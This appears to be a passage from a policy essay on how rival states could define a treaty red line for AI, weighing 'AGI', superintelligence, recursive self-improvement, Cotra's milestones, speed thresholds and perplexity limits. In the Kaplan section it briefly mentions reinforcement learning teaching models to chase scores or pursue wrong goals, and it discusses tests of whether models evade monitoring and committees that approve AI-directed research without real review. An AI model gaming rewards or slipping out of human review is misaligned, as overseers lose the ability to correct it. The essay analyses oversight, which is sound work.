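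A label that states use in this way has to meet four conditions. Rivals must mean the same thing by it. Its meaning must stay the same as AI improves, because a treaty can take years to negotiate and the best model rarely stays the best for more than a few months. It must correspond to the danger, so that states don't fight over harmless projects or overlook the dangerous one. And somebody outside the project must be able to check whether the label applies.

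"Nuclear test explosion" meets all four conditions fairly well, and much better than any term in AI does. The term meant much the same in the 1963 and 1996 treaties, states used the tests to develop better warheads, and instruments can usually detect a test from thousands of miles away. Even so, American officials have accused Russia of carrying out explosions too small for outsiders to detect.

### AGI

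The term AGI spread in the early 2000s, when every working AI system did one narrow job, such as reading postcodes or spotting credit card fraud. Helen Toner, lead author on *When AI Builds AI*, argues in a 2026 essay that the term was useful then because real systems were nowhere near any definition of it. She calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When all systems were far from it, people could use the term and understand one another without agreeing on a definition. The best systems now exceed some definitions and fall well short of others.

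Definitions of AGI differ on whether AI must match people or beat them, and on whether it must do so at every task or only at mental ones. Toner thinks these differences would hardly have mattered if AI had improved evenly, because it would have met all the definitions at about the same time. Instead it became superhuman at some tasks while it was still poor at others. In April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, serious people announced that AGI had arrived, while others thought it was still a decade or more away.

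OpenAI has defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at least met that definition. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, disagreed in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence and called for clearer milestones. If two well-informed American analysts can't agree on whether a product already on sale meets this definition, the US and Chinese governments probably won't agree either.

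For years, a great deal of money depended on the term "AGI". Under a clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who traced changes in the wording, reported in April that the clause appeared to have ended. The two companies were partners and had courts to settle a dispute, which rival nuclear powers do not.

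Hendrycks and Khoja call AGI a "vacuous" threshold and think a threat attached to it would do little to shape a rival's expectations. A month after publishing that view, they and others tried to make the term precise in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides human cognition into ten equally weighted abilities and scores each with tests adapted from those psychologists use on people. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, with long-term memory among GPT-5's worst gaps.

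A score would at least let two governments agree that an AI at 57% has not reached 100%, but the total is a poor guide to danger because it counts every ability equally. An AI that couldn't see or hear but had full marks for everything else would score 80% and might be an excellent AI researcher. An AI that lacked only mathematics and long-term memory would get the same score, though it could hardly do research at all.

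Tests of capability also become less useful as models improve. In July 2025, when Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). A saturated test is too easy to show which of two strong models is better. If two states had set a red line at 90% in July 2025, a model would have crossed it within fourteen months.

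METR's time horizon had the same problem earlier in the year. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, but the range ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Until METR added harder tasks, nobody could have said whether the model had passed a 20-hour threshold.

A new test can replace a saturated one, but each replacement reopens the argument about what to measure. In Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, computer scientist Amelia Hardy says it is hard to know whether a test measures what people care about. A state accused of crossing a capability threshold would have a strong incentive to make the same argument.

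### Superintelligence

Toner thinks "superintelligence" is still usable because, although it is as fuzzy as "AGI", today's systems are far enough from it that people have roughly the same thing in mind when they use the word. A commenter on the essay is less hopeful, having already noticed misleading definitions of superintelligence starting to spread.

The US government has since applied the word to AI that exists today. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" when they mean AI, although it left the legal definition of AI unchanged, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). The term would therefore cover a chatbot that helps people fill in tax forms. A Chinese diplomat who read both the order and Sanders's bill would find the same word used for software in American government offices and for a technology the bill would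 permanently ban.

Translators and lawyers could resolve that by defining the word in any agreement, and in its older sense the word does correspond to the danger. But a red line at superintelligence comes very late, when a rival may no longer be able to stop the project. There is also no test that would show how close the project is to that line.

### The case for naming the process

An inspector deciding whether a laboratory is engaged in recursive self-improvement (RSI) has to find out who is doing the research, not how capable the researcher is. Financial Express' *Anthropic warns AI on the brink of building itself* describes RSI as a method of growth and AGI as a level of capability, and notes that an AI can be good at RSI without being able to write poetry.

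The uneven abilities that make AGI a poor threshold therefore matter much less for recursive self-improvement. An AI could be very bad at driving, comforting a patient or understanding a joke and still design training runs well enough to start the process, so a government waiting for AGI could miss it. A government could also wrongly conclude that the process had started, because a country might have AI that met most definitions of AGI and still keep people in charge of all its research.

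A term that names the process is also more likely to keep its meaning. Whether a person chose the direction of a research project will be the same question in 2030 as it is now, however capable models become. Every definition based on human performance gets harder to apply as models pass people on one task after another.

RSI is also more closely tied to the danger than AGI is, because it refers to the mechanism that could turn a small lead into a large one. Toner's list of milestones that people could name instead of AGI starts with fully automated AI research, because it could lead to an intelligence explosion. But the connection is loose. A fully automated laboratory's progress might still level off, and sabotaging it would then risk a war over very little. Human researchers might also reach superintelligence without crossing any line that referred to RSI.

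RSI is hardest to defend as a threshold when it comes to verification, because inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can tell whether humans or AIs are directing the research. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threshold can be somewhat vague and still work. They argue that laws rely on terms such as "reasonable", and that tax law, one of the few fields that tries to avoid such terms, is particularly fragile. They expect states to clarify the line through continuing talks. The comparison with law is weaker than it looks, because "reasonable" works when a judge can decide what it means, and two states would have to agree on the meaning of "fully autonomous" themselves, probably during a crisis.

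A definition based on the process still needs some measure of ability. Anyone can set up a weak AI to modify itself overnight without supervision, and it will usually get nowhere. A definition that covered every such experiment would be useless, so it has to require that the process produce a better AI researcher. Inspectors could check this by comparing the new model with the old one, without having to compare it with a person.

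### RSI drifts too

Financial Express contrasts RSI with AGI and describes RSI as already entering practical use, citing as evidence that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code. But it defines RSI as a loop that runs without significant human intervention, which Anthropic doesn't claim to have. In September, *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) defined RSI as AI building better versions of itself without human guidance and concluded that it hadn't arrived.

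The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), observes that people use "RSI" for everything from tools that make human researchers more productive to an AI that bootstraps itself. Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, but estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. So RSI in the broadest sense is under way but, if Naam is right, far from running away. A threat against RSI in that sense would apply to every leading AI company in the world.

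OpenAI's staff describe a process that falls between these extremes. Scribner reports an employee saying that the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI running the experiments and correcting much of its own work. People still directed the experiments. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki uses "full recursive self-improvement" for a process with no human oversight and says the industry should obviously avoid it. He also reports that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. The word "full" distinguishes the process he wants to avoid from what AI already does, but it is easy to lose in a headline or a translation.

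Cunningham's collection of definitions gives some reason to keep the term anyway. Authors in this field constantly coin terms, and nobody reuses most of them. One example is PASTA, a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". "Recursive self-improvement" is one of the few that later authors adopted, so a diplomat could use it without first explaining a new acronym.

But not everyone who adopted the term uses it in the same way. Davidson and colleagues use it for AI systems that become increasingly capable of designing and improving themselves, a process that had begun by 2026. Anthropic's June essay uses it in a stricter sense, for a process that had not yet begun.

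Companies that are raising money have a motive to stretch the term, because they gain by appearing close to RSI. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that reports of Anthropic's accelerating research appeared just before it sold shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. If a foreign government threatened to sabotage anybody who started RSI, the same company would gain by appearing far from it, and the term's meaning could quickly narrow again.

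Salvaggio also asks what "self" refers to. In Yudkowsky's original picture, it was a single program that rewrote its own code. An automated laboratory has a model, training software, data, chips and perhaps a thousand employees, and an improvement to any of them speeds up the whole laboratory. A definition has to specify whether an AI that designs better chips, or better practice tasks for another company's model, is improving itself.

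"RSI" is still easier to define precisely than "AGI". Most disputes about RSI concern how much people direct the process, so two governments could agree on a written threshold. Disputes about AGI also concern which tasks count, which people to compare AI with, how reliable it must be and how much it may cost, and settling one of these questions leaves the others open.

### Measuring what people still contribute

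In an April 2026 essay in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes a more exact way to place a laboratory on that scale. She defines three milestones by what would happen to a field of work if all the people, or all the AI, disappeared from it.

Adequacy is the first point at which machines could make any progress without people. Farming has never reached it, because even modern farms, which would produce far less without tractors, would produce nothing without people. Parity comes when losing the AI would slow the work more than losing the people would. Supremacy comes when the work would go faster without the people, as is already true in chess, where a human partner only slows the computer down.

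A hypothetical laboratory makes 100 units of progress a year. It would make 30 without its AI and 45 without its people. Losing the AI would cut its progress by 70% and losing the people would cut it by 55%, so it has passed parity but still needs its people badly. Cotra's earlier, stricter definition of "full automation" required that losing the technical staff slow progress by less than 25%.

Cotra thought in April that AI research was close to adequacy and would probably reach it within a couple of years. Parity might take another couple of years, and supremacy less than a year after that, since a laboratory at parity would in effect have millions of researchers. She warns that changing the definition can double or triple the forecast time for anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years. Two intelligence services with the same information about a laboratory could therefore give their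 governments very different dates because one was forecasting adequacy and the other supremacy.

These milestones are precise, and they don't depend on whether AI resembles a person. Parity also fits what a rival would worry about, because from then on the leader's progress depends more on its chips than on its staff. But all three describe a hypothetical situation. Nobody would hand a laboratory over to AI that could barely run it, so adequacy could be reached without anyone noticing, as Cotra admits. She wouldn't have been completely shocked to learn that it already had been. A company could get some evidence by leaving one research team's work to AI for a month and comparing the results, but a foreign government could hardly demand that experiment, and a company could easily make it fail.

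### Thresholds based on speed

AI companies' safety policies include thresholds for automated AI research. The highest threshold in OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework was recursive self-improvement, which it equated with fully automated AI research. A model could reach it by being a superhuman research scientist, or by helping to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time the same advance took in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several months. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework had a threshold for AI that could fully automate the work of any of the company's AI research teams at a similar cost.

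OpenAI's second route tests speed, so an evaluator only has to decide whether progress has become much faster, not who was in charge. It also measures what a rival most fears, a gap that grows faster than the rival can respond. But it gives less warning, since the acceleration has to last for months before anyone can confirm it.

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold of "dramatic acceleration". After months of investigating the company with unusual access to its internal evidence, METR estimated in November that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Cotra read her colleagues' report and concluded that Anthropic had probably already crossed its threshold.

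The estimates range from 1.3 times the old pace, which few people would call a dramatic acceleration, to three times, which nearly everyone would. METR couldn't narrow this range any further, even with far more access than a foreign government could expect. Anthropic then removed some of the most informative evidence from the published report because, as Salvaggio explains, it might help competitors copy Anthropic's methods. A rival state would therefore have to trust the report's conclusions without seeing all the evidence for them.

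METR's estimate also shows that speed and autonomy are separate, since Anthropic's researchers were still choosing research directions when the pace of progress doubled. Anthropic might already have crossed a red line based on speed, even though it had not reached full autonomy. Speed can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI researchers, such as a large delivery of chips, so a state that threatened to attack over speed alone could end up attacking a rival for buying hardware.

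### A limit based on predicting text

Pachocki thinks AI could cause a sudden jump by taking part in just one stage of the process, research on pretraining, perhaps while people are still directing the laboratory. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pachocki saw OpenAI's models go quickly from failing at open mathematical problems to solving one after another, and he thinks pretraining research could see similarly rapid progress as soon as 2027. He thinks the usual discussion of recursive self-improvement misses this important possibility because it focuses on the moment when the last human leaves the process.

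This is a strong objection to a red line at full autonomy. Pachocki's alternative is to limit a level of capability, measured by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next token. OpenAI reports it in logarithmic form:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave the i-th token before seeing it. A lower figure means better prediction. If a model always gave the correct token a probability of 40%, its log-perplexity would be 0.92, and at 50% it would be 0.69.

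| Log-perplexity on OpenAI's own code | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | GPT-4, which could reason usefully in steps |
| 0.76 | The first groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Further transformative abilities that nobody can yet name |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they can show a specific advance in understanding and monitoring AI. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a series of such limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. Altman and Brockman called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ".

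Like RSI, perplexity doesn't require comparing a model with a person, and it has the added advantage of being a number. It should also stay useful longer than FrontierMath, because even an excellent model can't predict every word. But Pachocki lists four weaknesses. Companies use different data, so their scores are hard to compare. The score doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It leaves out progress made after pretraining, including the step-by-step reasoning that greatly improved recent models. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, so small improvements near that limit could reflect large gains in ability.

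The third weakness has already mattered a great deal. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that the perplexity of OpenAI's models barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nearly all the progress in that period came from later training and from reasoning. The same post quotes Yudkowsky's objection that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. A government could therefore enforce a limit of 0.70 without knowing which abilities it was preventing.

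Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief scientist, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He agrees that the industry must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and he calls pretraining loss (another name for log-perplexity) an excellent research tool. But he thinks loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives figures that Kaplan used to compare loss with Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index.

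| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was far more capable. The difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Kaplan fears that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. He also expects companies to game any single number used to limit them.

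A cap on training compute would have had a similar gap. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer, so a cap at that level would not have covered them.

Kaplan would use several measures: tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, estimates of how much AI speeds up research, outside auditors based inside companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to develop its successor. The last three concern the research process. Kaplan and Pachocki both want to prevent RSI from happening without human oversight, and disagree mainly about what to measure. A treaty could likewise name the process it aims to prevent and use several measurements as warning signs, so that the definition of RSI didn't depend on any one of them.

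### One project under every label

A hypothetical national laboratory passes through four stages. The pace column shows its rate of progress relative to its rate before it used AI, which is also the rate it would fall back to if it lost its AI.

| Stage | Who directs the research | Pace | Pace without the people | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI writes 90% of the code, and people choose every experiment | 1.3 | 0 | 0.77 |
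| 2 | AI proposes and runs experiments, and people set the goals and judge the results | 2 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| 3 | AI sets the goals and designs the next model, and a committee approves each generation | 5 | 4 | 0.74 |
| 4 | AI designs and trains each generation without asking anyone | 10 | 10 | 0.67 |

Most of the gains up to stage 3 come from reinforcement learning, so the pretraining loss hardly changes. At stage 4 the AI discovers a better pretraining method. The AI never learns to understand sound, because its work doesn't require it. Bringing the committee back at stage 4 would cut the pace from ten to eight.

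| Line | When the laboratory crosses it |
|---|---|
| "Super Intelligence", as US agencies use the term | Before stage 1 |
| RSI, if it means any AI that speeds up AI research | Stage 1 |
| Adequacy | Stage 2 |
| Twice the old pace | Stage 2 |
| Parity | Stage 3 |
| RSI, if it means that AI directs the making of its successor | Stage 3 or 4, depending on the committee |
| Intelligence recursion, or fully autonomous research | Stage 4 |
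| Supremacy | Stage 4 |
| A pretraining loss below 0.70 | Stage 4 |
| AGI, if it means full marks on all ten abilities | Never, because the AI can't understand sound |
| Superintelligence | Possibly after stage 4 |

A rival's position worsens most sharply between stages 2 and 3, when the pace rises from two to five times the old one. Parity is reached there, but no company would announce it, and the thresholds that are easier to measure come earlier or later. If a rival waits for full autonomy, the leader works at five times the old pace throughout stage 3, but a rival that acts at stage 1 would be threatening war over a better programming tool.

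How much people still direct the research at stage 3 depends on the committee. If its members spend six weeks examining each proposed generation, sometimes refuse, and can make the AI follow a different line of research, people are still directing the work to some degree. If they approve every proposal within an hour because they can't follow the reasoning, the laboratory is practically at stage 4. A government that had promised not to run fully autonomous research would be tempted to keep a committee that approves everything.

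### What a fixed definition would have to state

A workable definition of RSI would need to specify who counts as directing the research. Requiring "a human in the loop" is too weak, because a committee that approves every proposal without examining it would qualify. A stronger requirement would be that named people choose the main lines of research and review each new generation before training starts, with the authority to refuse and enough time and information to review it properly. The definition could also set a minimum review period and require the laboratory to record what the reviewers asked and which proposals they rejected.

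A rule that names the process would have to say which work counts. Pretraining, later training and the design of practice tasks clearly belong, since an AI that controlled any of them could greatly change the next model. Chip design is a harder case, because including it would close a loophole but would also cover chip companies whose software already does much of their design work.

The definition would have to state how much recursion breaks the agreement. Waiting until one AI has built a second and the second has built a third would leave no doubt, but the rival might lose several months. A safer threshold would be the first handover, when a laboratory lets a model direct the development of a successor meant to take over the same job. The laboratory would then have broken the agreement even if the successor was no better.

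A minimum size would exempt students and small companies from a rule that names the process. A-Evolve-Training ran four rounds of model improvement with no human in the loop, but it was too small to concern any government. The simplest measure of size is the number of chips, which inspectors can count. The limit would have to fall every year to stay equally strict, because better software reduces the number of chips needed for the same research.

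The combined definition might be that a developer is carrying out recursive self-improvement if it uses more than the agreed number of chips to develop a model, lets AI systems choose the direction of that research and decide which results to keep without the agreed human review, and intends the new model to take over those decisions.

Under that wording, the laboratory in the example crosses the line at stage 3 if its committee is a formality, and at stage 4 otherwise. It doesn't cross the line at stage 2, so the wording doesn't address Pachocki's worry about a sudden jump while people are still in charge. The two states could separately agree that either side must accept an inspection, though not sabotage, if its research runs at more than, say, three times its earlier pace. They would also have to decide in advance what happens when inspectors disagree about whether a review was genuine,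 since a developer would have most reason to obscure that.
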